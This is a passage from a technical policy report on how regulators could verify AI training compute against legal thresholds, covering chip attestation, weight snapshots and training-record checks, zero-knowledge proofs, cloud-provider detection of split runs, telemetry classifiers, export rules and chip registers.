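Owners who never request a report are a more immediate problem. In the uses that Birkholz and colleagues describe, a device usually needs good evidence to get something, such as access to a company network. A chip can train a model without a regulator's permission, so its owner can leave protected mode off. The regulator can learn nothing from a missing report unless the law requires one and the regulator has a list of the chips that should have sent reports.

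Older and consumer chips may not support attestation at all. Nvidia introduced protected mode with the H100's generation, so the older A100s that Macrocosmos used for Orion-100B lack it. According to *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), Nvidia's hardware attestation requires data-centre chips and is unavailable to users of current consumer cards. That would rule out the 1,700 graphics cards in Node0. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) excludes consumer cards from its analysis of international agreements and notes that older and general-purpose chips lack built-in security.

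Consumer cards are the smaller gap in attestation for now, because a few thousand H100s could exceed the EU's training-compute threshold more easily than volunteers pooling consumer cards could. Those H100s can all attest to their identity and firmware, but their owners have no general duty to use this feature.

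## Logging weights on the chip and checking the training record

Under a duty to report, a regulator would know which firmware a chip was running but not what the chip had computed. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes finding that out from the chip's memory. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) Training changes a model's weights at every step, in a way that depends on the data, the settings and the random starting values, so a copy of the weights can identify the run that produced it. The design still has several unsolved problems and is not a working system.

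### The three stages

1. On the chip, the firmware interrupts the work at random moments and copies the weights in memory to the owner's storage. It also hashes the copy, and either keeps the hash where the owner cannot change it or signs it and sends it to a server that the regulator trusts.
2. In the data centre, the developer keeps a training record of every run: the settings, the random seed, the data in the order of use, and checkpoints of the weights. For each snapshot, the developer must supply the record that explains it.
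3. In the supply chain, governments trace chips from the factory to their owners, so that inspectors know which chips exist. Inspectors then pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering.

The owner cannot pass off other weights as the original copy, because they would give a different hash. To have the record checked, the owner loads the weights and data into an isolated group of machines that both sides trust. These machines run the checks and report only whether the record passed, so the inspector does not have to see the weights or the data.

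Shavit assumes that owners will break the rules only if they can still appear compliant, and that they cannot tamper with a chip without leaving traces. Refusing to cooperate would itself count against them.

The scheme also assumes that the most capable models will keep needing large numbers of data-centre chips. It leaves out consumer devices, partly because Shavit considers it unacceptable to police people's personal computers. In 2023 this exclusion mattered little, because an H100 could exchange data with its neighbours at 900 gigabytes per second and a gaming card at only 64. Shavit cited SWARM as a sign that the gap might matter less in future, and Node0 has since trained a small model on consumer cards, a run the scheme would miss. The scheme does cover runs split across several data centres, as long as each uses high-end chips, so it would cover Covenant-72B, which was trained on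 B200s.

Some data-centre chips would go unmonitored too. Many older ones lack the necessary security features. Firmware also cannot reliably distinguish training from work such as climate modelling, so Shavit would exempt a share of the chips until someone solves that problem.

### How many chips inspectors must sample

Suppose a fraction f of all chips took part in a run. A randomly chosen chip then has a probability of 1 − f of having had nothing to do with it, and all s inspected chips are uninvolved with probability (1 − f)^s. The chance P of finding at least one participant, and the number of inspections needed for a given P, are therefore

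P = 1 − (1 − f)^s

s = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − f)

If 1 per cent of the chips took part, a 95 per cent chance of detection requires

ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 298 inspections.

For a run just above the EU's threshold, the fraction may be far smaller. Such a run takes about 2,900 H100s for 90 days, including an extra 10% for slow links. The next table compares this run with other cases, treating each of the world's 15.7 million H100-equivalents as one chip.

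| Chips in the run | Chips in the pool | Share taking part | Inspections for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% | 300 |
| 2,900 | 1.5 million (Colossus 2) | 0.19% | 1,500 |
| 2,900 | 15.7 million (world) | 0.018% | 16,000 |
| 100,000 | 15.7 million (world) | 0.64% | 470 |

Random inspection therefore works well for finding frontier runs, but finding runs near a fixed threshold takes many more inspections. It also works better when a single owner's chips are used for the run. If many owners each lend a few chips, no owner's share is large enough to show up in a small sample, so Shavit proposes treating all owners as one worldwide pool.

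Shavit's own calculation allows for the possibility that a participating chip has not logged a snapshot. If chips save one every ten days on average, a chip logs three in a typical month, and the chance that it logs none is e^(−3), or 5 per cent. The fraction f therefore shrinks to 0.95f. The worked example is a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP on chips three times as fast as an H100, at full speed, in a world with 10 million of them. To finish in 30 days, the run needs about 1,270 chips. For a 90 per cent chance of finding one of them each month,

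s = ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 0.95 × 1,270 ÷ 10,000,000) ≈ 19,000,

which comes to about 232,000 inspections a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that is 232 people, slightly fewer than the 280 nuclear inspectors whom the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. Sampling 16,000 chips every 90 days would take only about 66,000 inspections a year. Most of the difference comes from Shavit's aim of catching a run within a month.

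Shavit also finds that an organiser gains almost nothing by using fewer chips for longer, because inspectors then have more time to find one. The chance of detection falls by less than 5 per cent. A snapshot from early in a run does not show that the run later passed the limit, so Shavit guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. To be sure of catching runs at 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would have to put half that figure into the formula, which roughly doubles the sample.

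### Re-running parts of the record

A snapshot is useful only if inspectors can tell a true training record from an invented one. Repeating every run in full would cost as much compute as the original runs. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced a cheaper test, meant for developers who want to prove that they trained a model they claim to own:

1. The verifier checks that the starting weights look random.
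2. It picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints.
3. For each pair, it loads the earlier checkpoint and repeats the training steps that follow, using the recorded data and settings.
4. It accepts the segment if the result is close enough to the later checkpoint.

The sampling formula applies here as well. If 5 per cent of the segments are false, re-running 59 segments gives a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false one. If only one segment in 1,000 is false, the same chance requires re-running about 3,000.

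*Proof-of-Learning* considers only forgers who spend less compute than the original run. A developer hiding a forbidden run might spend more, and already has a genuine record to alter. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, therefore set a stricter goal, proof-of-training-data, which requires the developer to show which data produced the weights. They add two safeguards to re-running.

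First, the developer must derive the run's random seed from a hash of the whole dataset. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing a single item in the dataset changes the whole run. The developer therefore cannot choose starting weights to fit a false account of the training.

The other safeguard uses the model's short-term memory. For a piece of training text d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues calculate

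M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d.

If the loss is 3.2 on unseen text and 3.1 on d, M is 0.1. M peaks just after the model has trained on d and then fades. If the training record is true, each portion of the data should therefore have its highest M at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it. Testing 1 per cent of the data is enough to see this pattern. The new checks add about 1.3 per cent to the compute of the original run, not counting any re-running.

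The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Choi and colleagues produced several kinds of false record and tested each:

- When they joined parts of two different runs, the weights jumped at the join, and later checkpoints showed no memory of the earlier data.
- When they invented checkpoints by blending real ones, the memory pattern disappeared.
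- When they secretly added data to one segment, the memory test missed it, because the verifier had no copy of the extra text. But the weights moved unusually far in that segment, and re-running it exposed the difference. This worked with 50 per cent more text of the same kind and with 5 per cent of computer code.
- When they skipped some of the declared data, the memory test gave a good estimate of the share left out, even at 5 per cent.

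Undeclared data matters most for a compute threshold, since each hidden token adds 6N FLOP, where N is the number of model parameters. A small addition to a few segments can escape the tests, but it would barely change the total. Scale and scope are more serious limits. By the 6ND formula, where D is the number of training tokens, the GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, and the EU's threshold is 1.5 million times higher. The protocol also does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its training data during the run and the developer cannot commit to that data beforehand.

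Later work has tested larger models. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) combine quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional re-runs. They report little extra work for the developer on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Their tests included replicas with weights split across several chips.

### Why an honest re-run may not match

Even an accurate record may fail an exact comparison, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Each type of chip divides long sums among its circuits in its own way, so the order of additions varies between types. Over thousands of training steps,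 the small differences grow until the weights no longer match.

Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data accept small differences between the original training and the auditor's rerun, which leaves some room for a forger. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) eliminates these differences. The developer and the auditor both calculate with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer. They usually round to the same value. When a result lies close to the boundary between two rounded values, the developer logs the direction of rounding, and the auditor follows the log if its own rounding would differ.

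With this method, three types of Nvidia chip produced identical weights for models with 23 million and 117 million parameters. It made the developer's training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and the auditor's 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. If the two sides still disagree, they compare hashes of their checkpoints, halving the search range each time until they find the first step that differs. For a run of 110,000 steps, 17 comparisons would be enough. *Verde* (2025) describes a refereed procedure for customers who outsource their training jobs, as in the Gensyn market.

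The rounding log is a bigger obstacle than the extra time. It used about 20 megabytes per step for the 117-million-weight model, which processed 512 tokens per step. At that rate, a log for Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion tokens would fill more than 40 petabytes, even without allowing for the much larger model. The auditor used less than a millionth of the logged decisions, so a better way to predict disagreements could shrink the log greatly. Srivastava and colleagues left distributed training to future work.

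Another solution is to fix the order of the arithmetic so that every chip gives the same answer without a log. *OPEN-1B* (2026) explains that repeatable results on a single type of chip are not enough for this, and documents a pretraining run in which anyone can check any step, bit for bit, on Nvidia chips, ordinary processors or Apple computers. In *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, Yang and Deng (2026) reconstructed the hidden arithmetic of an Nvidia software library and built tools that determine whether two compiled programs will give identical results. Numerical mismatch therefore looks like a solvable engineering problem, at least for a developer who prepares for inspection from the start.

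### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation gave a particular result without revealing anything else about its inputs. In principle, a developer could use one to prove a result to an inspector without handing over weights or data, even to an isolated cluster. But these proofs take a lot of computation. One system that Srivastava and colleagues compared with their own took 22 minutes to prove a single training step on 16 images for a model with 10 million weights.

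Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, quote an overhead of about 500,000-fold for existing methods, an estimate from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They argue that a different design, published in June 2026, would add only 2 to 10 per cent to the developer's training costs. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the model's design, the data and the starting weights.
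2. During training, the chips hash their intermediate results, while independent devices record the traffic between nodes.
3. The auditor picks a step and some entries in its tables of results at random. The developer repeats that step and proves that those entries are correct.

If 1 per cent of entries contain an error, an auditor who checks 4,605 entries at random has a probability of 0.99^4,605, or about 10^(−20), of missing it. Each proof could also update a running total of FLOP and fail if the total passed a preset limit, as a regulator with a compute threshold would want.

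The overhead is low because the scheme proves only a small sample of the run. By the paper's figures, even a sampled proof of one step for a model with 405 billion weights would occupy 1,024 chips for about seven hours. The 2 to 10 per cent overhead is also an estimate. Most of it comes from making the chips' arithmetic repeatable, which the team says adds 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a full language model in the arithmetic that chips use, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the riskiest part of their plan. They estimate that a deployable prototype is about three years away.

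The design is incomplete for scattered hardware because an auditor would need a recording device on every link between nodes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list training across several sites as an open problem, especially where different parties control the links. Mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning are also open problems. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tentatively favors re-running samples on isolated machines, with zero-knowledge proofs as an option once they mature.

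Another kind of proof takes less computation and covers only the finished model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a hidden model performs on chosen text. Proving the main operations of a model with 13 billion weights took 131 seconds. Because the proof does not cover the training steps, their number does not affect the computation needed. This also means the proof cannot show how much compute the training took.

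### What a snapshot shows when the model is split

Shavit's scheme is designed for a single developer who holds the full record of a run. How well it works on scattered hardware depends on what the sampled chip had in memory.

| Contents of memory | What a snapshot shows | Match with a declared run | What else the inspector needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replica | The model's size and one node's weights at that moment | Yes, if the record covers that node | The node's data and optimiser values, and the other nodes' messages |
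| Shard within a node | A slice of the weights, but not the model's size | Yes, by re-running a segment and comparing the slice | The other shards and the training record |
| A few pipeline layers | The layers' weights, but not how many other layers exist | Only with the organiser's help | The data that entered the stage from both sides, or all the other stages |
| Model that only generates text | One version of a model, which the chip did not change | Yes, if the organiser declared that version | Evidence of where the text went |

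From a full replica, the inspector can count the weights, N, but not the training tokens, D. In DiLoCo and its relatives, a replica matches the shared weights only at the start of a round. To reproduce a snapshot from the middle of a round, the inspector must start from the shared weights and repeat that node's own steps. This requires the node's AdamW values and, with SparseLoCo, its list of unsent changes. For Covenant-72B, with about 17 contributions per round, a checkpoint containing the shared weights and every contributor's AdamW values and unsent changes would take up about 15 terabytes at four bytes per number. The shared weights alone would take up less than 0.3 terabytes, but the inspector could not reproduce the mid-round snapshots without the other values.

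Shavit's proposal is also hard to apply to nodes that join late. It would require every run to begin from verifiably random weights, so that nobody could report one long run as several short ones. But a node that joined Covenant-72B halfway began from weights that others had trained, as did every contributor to the Teutonic-I relay. Inspectors would have to accept such starting points and trace each one back through earlier records, possibly kept by strangers in other countries.

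Shavit designed the scheme to handle shards. A shard contains millions or billions of numbers, so two different runs are very unlikely to produce the same one. Shavit argues that faking the rest of a model around a real shard would probably be as hard as faking a whole record, but gives only an intuition, not a proof. A shard doesn't show whether it came from a large run or a small one, so the owner must keep records for every run on a sampled chip, including trivial ones. The operator of a node like those in Covenant-72B can supply the missing shards.

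A volunteer in a pipeline like Pluralis-8B's can't do that, because the other stages and the record of the whole run are elsewhere. An inspector could re-run one stage alone, but only with the activations and gradients that the neighbouring stages had sent it. With the dimensions of Snewin's example and 2,048 passages per step, the activations entering a stage total 137 gigabytes per step, or about 1.4 gigabytes after 100-fold compression. Storing them for a sample of segments is feasible, but someone would have to decide to do so before the run.

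*SENTINEL* (2026) shows how an organiser can check stages while training continues. Separate verifier nodes examine the workers' activations and gradients. But one faulty node contaminates everything after it, so honest nodes further along may appear faulty too. An inspector with access to only one stage would face the same problem. The changing transforms of Long and colleagues would make checking harder still, because re-running a segment that spans a deleted transform would produce different weights from those in the snapshot.

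The weights on a chip that only generates text are easier to match to a declared version, because the chip copies them instead of calculating them. Rounding therefore causes no mismatch, and an unaltered copy gives exactly the declared hash. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, also reproduced generated text bit for bit without access to the same type of Nvidia chip. An inspector with the right information could therefore confirm that a particular model wrote a particular answer. As with INTELLECT-2's fingerprints, this would not show whether someone later used the answer for training.

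Measuring the chip's power supply doesn't answer that question either. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), a current sensor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows in which a chip declared for other work was really training. But it would rightly raise no alarm for a chip that only generates text for INTELLECT-2's reinforcement learning. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and generating text may stop being a reliable basis for rules. That distinction already fails for reinforcement learning with scattered text generators.

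### Declared and undeclared runs

Most of these methods verify a run that its developer has declared. The developer wants to pass, so it saves checkpoints, fixes the data order and answers questions. *SciCheck* (2026) is explicitly limited to declared runs. A scientist posts a complete plan before the official run, and a verifier later re-runs random segments of that run. The record omits any training the scientist did before posting the plan. That is reasonable for confirming a scientific result, but a regulator would also need to know about undeclared runs.

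*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats the search for undeclared computing as a separate task with two parts. Inspectors must rule out both undeclared uses of the chips they know about and the existence of large groups of chips they don't. A violator would target the weakest check, so the whole system is only about as strong as that check.

Snapshots help with the chips that inspectors know about, because the owner has to explain every snapshot. If a snapshot matches no declared run, the inspector has evidence of an undeclared run without having known in advance what to look for. A missing record is a strong reason to suspect a company that trains its own models. A volunteer in a pipeline may honestly have no record to give, so in that case a missing record is only a lead, and the inspector's next step is to find the organiser.

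An owner could instead account for all its computing, so that too little remained for a hidden run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this method and an obstacle to it. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10^25 FLOP may have used 1.5 × 10^25. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP over 90 days would use only 2.6 per cent of the capacity. The accounts would have to be accurate to within that percentage, and a modest error about repeated calculations could exceed it.

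Snapshots do not help with chips that inspectors do not know about, and the sampling formula makes detection look more likely than it is because it counts only the chips in the pool. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes scattered chips in its definition of a large cluster only if a single entity controls them. A network of hundreds of independent owners falls outside that definition, even if its chips together train one model.

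## Adding up device records into a whole training run

Even with an honest record from every chip, a regulator would have to work out which records to add together. In 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40 per cent of its peak speed, an H100 performs

(990 × 10^12) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP.

A run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would therefore need about 2,900 such chips, or about 180 nodes of 16. Each node's record would show 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 0.5% of the threshold.

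Any company that kept two eight-chip servers busy for the same 100 days would have the same figure in its records. An alarm set at 5 × 10^22 FLOP would go off for every node in the run and for all of those companies. The world's 15.7 million H100-equivalents would make about 980,000 groups of 16 chips. If only a tenth of those groups were this busy, the run's 180 nodes would be among about 98,000 groups setting off the alarm.

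### What could join the records

Five kinds of information could show that two records belong to the same run.

| Link | Who holds it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Common run identifier | The organiser, and the training software on each node | The organiser declares the run and gives every node the same identifier |
| Matching weight fingerprints | Chip owners, or a server that the regulator trusts | Chips log their weights, and different nodes log identical ones |
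| Signed messages between devices | The devices that send and receive them | Chips sign what they exchange, and so does any machine in between |
| Customer identity | Cloud providers | Each customer appears under one name, at every provider |
| Timing and volume of traffic | Cloud providers and network operators | Nodes exchange enough data, regularly enough, to stand out |

If device records carried a run identifier, the regulator could add up the FLOP recorded under each one. This works only for organisers who declare their runs, and even then the total can be too high. The Covenant-72B training run left out nearly a third of its active participants' work, so their combined records would add up to about 1.4 times the compute that went into the model.

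Weight fingerprints don't need a declaration, but they match only if the weights are identical. Replicas one training step apart have completely different hashes. In Covenant-72B, the replicas had identical weights only from the end of one exchange until the first step of the next round, which is at most 40 seconds in every 21 minutes. Snapshots taken at random moments would almost never match, although an inspector with access to the weights could see that they were similar. In a pipeline, nodes with different layers have no weights in common.

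Fingerprints can also match on unrelated devices. Thousands of customers may run the same published model to generate text, and all their chips would log the same hash. A match is therefore meaningful only if the weights are still changing or haven't been published.

Signed messages would be the most informative link, because an inspector who found one node could follow its messages to the others. No current product signs them, and nodes don't always send them directly to each other. In Covenant-72B, the messages went through an online storage service, so an inspector who found one node would have needed the service's logs to find the rest.

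Cloud providers already collect information on customer identity and traffic, which is why most proposals for finding split runs begin with them.

### Detecting split runs in the cloud

The most detailed proposal comes from Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. They assume that fewer than ten cloud providers could host a frontier run, and that these providers measure each job without reading the customer's code or data. The providers would also have to know their customers and report large jobs to one another or to a central body. Seferis and Fist also assume that a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months. The method is meant to make a hidden run take three years or more, by which time its model would be out of date.

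It works as follows:

1. The provider asks what each job is for. If the customer declares it as training, the provider records it as training.
2. For every other job, the provider compares three figures with set limits: total operations, operations per second, and the bandwidth between nodes. A job above all three limits counts as training, and a job above one or two as "potentially training".
3. For each customer, the provider adds up the operations of all such jobs that ran one after another.
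4. It does the same for jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, and then for both kinds together.
5. If the combined operations or the combined speed pass a limit, an inspector investigates.

Seferis and Fist ran no experiments on this, so they report no detection rate. Instead, they reasoned through three cases. If a customer splits a run into successive jobs, the records add up to the same total as for one long job. If the jobs run in parallel, they must exchange updates, and Seferis and Fist argue that even a thousandfold reduction in traffic would leave a large, regular flow. If a customer disguises a job, the disguise can add activity but cannot remove the operations that training needs. They conclude that detection is probably feasible.

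The argument about successive jobs is convincing if the provider knows they all come from one customer. The argument about parallel jobs depends on how much data the nodes exchange. The experiments available to Seferis and Fist used four servers and models with at most a billion weights. In the later and far larger Covenant-72B run, each participant downloaded up to 2.7 terabytes a day even after heavy compression, a volume that a provider could certainly measure. But Kryś and colleagues caution that traffic is a less reliable sign of training when nodes synchronise infrequently.

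A bigger limitation for scattered runs is that the method adds up each customer's jobs separately. If each of Covenant-72B's 70 or more participants had rented chips under its own name, the provider would have calculated a separate total for each. A regulator could also apply the data-exchange test across customers, but that would mean comparing the traffic of unrelated companies.

The limit on total operations would also have to be low. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest examining jobs from 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold. A hundredth of the EU's threshold is 10^23 FLOP, and each 16-chip node in the opening example performs just over half that, so it would fall below the limit. The tests of speed and bandwidth might still flag such a node. To be sure of including it, the regulator would have to lower the limit on operations and would then examine many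 more ordinary customers.

A smaller problem is that the procedure checks every possible subset of a customer's jobs, and thirty jobs have about a billion subsets. Adding a job never lowers the total number of operations, so for the limit on that total, it is enough to check the largest group of connected jobs.

Seferis and Fist themselves note that parallel training could defeat the method if the jobs exchange almost no data. Their example is a mixture-of-experts model whose experts train separately before a developer combines them. Detection would be even harder if the jobs could be small, for instance if a hundred jobs each did a hundredth of the work. Nobody has shown that such training works for frontier models. The closest example is the Teutonic-I relay, whose participants exchanged nothing while they trained.

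Seferis and Fist write that regulators might need hardware attestation if such training became practical. But separately trained experts would leave separate device records, so attestation would help only if it also recorded where each set of weights came from and where it went. Seferis and Fist also warn that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, so a regulator would have to keep revising the limits.

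### What cloud providers check and what they share

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which Seferis and Fist build on, considers it fairly easy for one provider to recognise a run spread over its own data centres, because it can see all of them. With several providers, nobody can see the whole run. If nine companies each hosted 20 of the 180 nodes, each would see about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or 11 per cent of the EU's threshold, so none would have anything to report even if all nine kept perfect records.

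Heim and Pilz told Transformer that a government programme for sharing data between providers could prevent developers from splitting a run among providers to stay below the reporting threshold. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* had already recommended monitoring cloud use below that threshold, partly to detect this practice, known as structuring. *Governing Through the Cloud* adds that if frontier runs keep growing exponentially, the number of providers needed for a split run would have to grow with them, but this does not help with a fixed threshold such as the EU's.

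According to Seferis and Fist, cloud companies know their customers' names, billing addresses, card details, internet addresses, access times and device identifiers. But CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that US providers have no binding duty to verify customers or to pass that information to the government. It expects providers to know more about their largest customers, but says this informal awareness is no substitute for a system of verification and reporting.

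US export rules have begun to require more. For years they hardly touched rented computing. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, known as BIS, decided in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its rules, and it confirmed this in 2014. Three recent measures go further:

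- Since January 2026, licences for certain chip exports to China have required the recipient to screen remote users with "rigorous" identity checks, as the Federal Register (2026) records. The exporter must describe those checks and list the intended remote users from certain countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.
- Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries. BIS (2026) describes the aim as preventing customers from getting round chip restrictions by renting access in third countries.
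- Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would redefine exports to include remote access. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that BIS could then issue rules under which cloud providers would have to verify both buyers and end users.

The November rule is especially relevant because it adds together computing power across sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that computing power counts as significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", either at one data centre or across "linked data centers". Linked data centres are facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Running for 100 days at 40 per cent of peak speed, they would perform 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP,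 a quarter of the EU's threshold.

The rule shows that a government can write a law that counts several sites together. But it counts the capacity available to certain customers, not the operations in a run. It is also unclear whether independently owned nodes that exchange updates over the internet would form a "unified whole". The identity checks in all three measures concern who the customer is and where it is headquartered, so a provider could carry them out perfectly without learning that two approved customers were training the same model.

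### When the owner is also the user

Privately owned hardware has no provider between the regulator and the user, so no outside party bills the user, checks their identity or measures the job. The owner holds the usage records and may have the most reason to alter them.

Kryś and colleagues describe a possible substitute in open networks, where nodes use cryptographic proofs to verify one another's work. A network that pays strangers needs to know who contributed what, so its records could help an inspector identify the participants and estimate their total contribution. A company that trains in secret on its own machines does not need to publish such records.

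For those machines, the regulator would depend on signed records from the chips and on a register of owners. Internet providers could still see how much data a site exchanged, but encryption would normally hide the content. An inspector who found one node would have to look for the others. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends coordinated inspections, because some runs continue after losing individual nodes.

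### How false alarms swamp true ones

A regulator could narrow the search by first identifying the chips that are training anything. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to do this with nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They collected the readings once a second from nine types of chip during 1,404 runs, which included training, text generation, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Some of the training was disguised. The extra computing in the backward pass affects a chip's power use, which helps distinguish training from other work.

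The program, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), classified the readings in 30-second windows with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It recognised 98.9 per cent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the other work as training. It detected between 43 and 87 per cent of training hidden by the most difficult kinds of disguise when it had not seen them before.

These are good results for such simple measurements, but they would produce an enormous number of false alarms. Suppose the owners of 10 million chips say that they are not training, and 2,900 of those chips belong to a hidden run. If p is the share of chips in the run, r the share of training that the program recognises and a its false-alarm rate, then

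share of alarms that are true = rp ÷ (rp + a(1 − p)).

Here p is 0.00029, r is 0.989 and a is 0.0306. The program would correctly flag about 2,870 chips and wrongly flag about 306,000, so only 0.9 per cent of the alarms would be true. The next table shows how much lower the false-alarm rate would have to be.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
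| 3.06% | 306,000 | 2,870 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 2,870 | 22% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 2,870 | 74% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 2,870 | 97% |

For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.03 per cent, a hundredth of the measured 3.06 per cent. The rate for honest customers may be lower than the measured one, since Rahman and Tajdari report that the program made no mistakes on new runs of undisguised work when it had already learned from the same types of chip. But their collection contained only about 540 runs of anything other than training. By the reasoning behind the inspection formula, 540 runs without a mistake show with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 0.55 per cent. Showing that it is below 0.03 per cent would take more than 10,000 independent runs without a mistake.

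Watching for longer does not necessarily help. There are 288,000 windows of 30 seconds in 100 days, so if a single suspicious window were enough to set off the alarm, nearly every chip would eventually do so. Requiring many suspicious windows would remove occasional errors, but not false alarms from a weather model that resembles training all the time. Counting nodes instead of chips does not help much either, because the chips in a node usually work on the same job and are misclassified together. That leaves about 19,000 false alarms and 180 true ones, the same proportion as before.

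Links between the nodes would help far more. Suppose an inspector compares the traffic of all the flagged nodes, and two unrelated nodes appear to match once in a thousand comparisons. An honest node would match about 19 others by chance. A node in the run would match up to about 180 more, and those would also match one another. The run would then stand out as a dense group even though most of the alarms were false. This assumes that chance matches are independent, but a single company's sites also exchange data on regular schedules and could form groups of their own. Those groups would need an explanation, but there would be far fewer of them than the 19,000 flagged nodes.

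The classifier also detects only whether a chip is training, so it cannot distinguish a job that is part of a larger run from the small training jobs that many companies run openly. Like Kimpson's current sensor, it would miss machines that only generate text for reinforcement learning.

Rahman and Tajdari note that users can adjust the program's sensitivity. A regulator looking for secret training might accept many false alarms, while a cloud company would want to avoid accusing its customers. Seferis and Fist also accept extra inspections, arguing that there are few providers and few companies that can pay for a frontier run. That is reasonable when searching among a dozen firms with huge clusters, but with millions of chips in nodes of 16, the inspections would cost far more than the classifier.

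### Privacy and trade secrets

The readings that Rahman and Tajdari used do not include a customer's data, code or weights. But months of readings could reveal when a company started and stopped training and how many chips it used, which a competitor would like to know. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists classification that preserves customers' privacy as an unsolved problem, especially when a customer splits work across several accounts or providers.

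Linking records requires more disclosure than classifying them. Cloud providers compete, and some also develop AI models, so an AI company would have good reason to object if its provider shared usage records with the others. Reporting to a regulator instead avoids part of this problem. Seferis and Fist suggest replacing legal names with customer identifiers. But a customer would need the same identifier at every provider for its records to be joined. Some central body would therefore need to know which company each identifier stood for. That body would hold a detailed account of the whole industry's computing, and a leak could do considerable damage.

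The amount of detail also matters in US law. *Compute Monitoring*, a note from the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, considers it constitutional to require reports of objective figures, such as processing power or the length of a training run. It objects to invasive disclosures of data and argues that forcing providers to build ways around encryption would violate the First Amendment. On this view, most of the figures in Seferis and Fist's method would be acceptable, but a demand for a customer's weights would be much harder to defend.

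A regulator could therefore collect totals, speeds and customer identifiers routinely, and ask for traffic logs or weight fingerprints only when several records seemed to belong to the same training run. This would spare most customers the more intrusive checks. But every customer with 16 or more busy chips would have to file the routine reports, including many small firms and university laboratories. The later requests might also meet resistance. *Compute Monitoring* argues that customers keep a reasonable expectation of privacy when they protect their data by technical means, and protected mode on a rented chip is clearly one such means.

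## Chip registers, location checks and licences

Routine reports cover only the chips whose owners file them. The same is true of attestation, weight snapshots and random inspections, so each of these schemes depends on the share of the world's chips that it reaches. Epoch AI counted 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. Suppose 1 per cent of them were unaccounted for. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, they could perform

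157,000 × (3.4 × 10^21) ≈ 5 × 10^26 FLOP

in 100 days, about as much as Grok 4's training run. Scattering would reduce what that compute achieved. In groups of 16, the chips would form about 9,800 nodes, and Epoch AI's rough extrapolation for 10,000 nodes divides the effective compute by six. The result would match a central run of about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, still nine times the EU's threshold.

| Share of the stock not covered | Chips (H100-equivalents) | FLOP in 100 days, before losses |
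|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.57 million | 5.4 × 10^27 |
| 1% | 157,000 | 5.4 × 10^26 |
| 0.1% | 15,700 | 5.4 × 10^25 |
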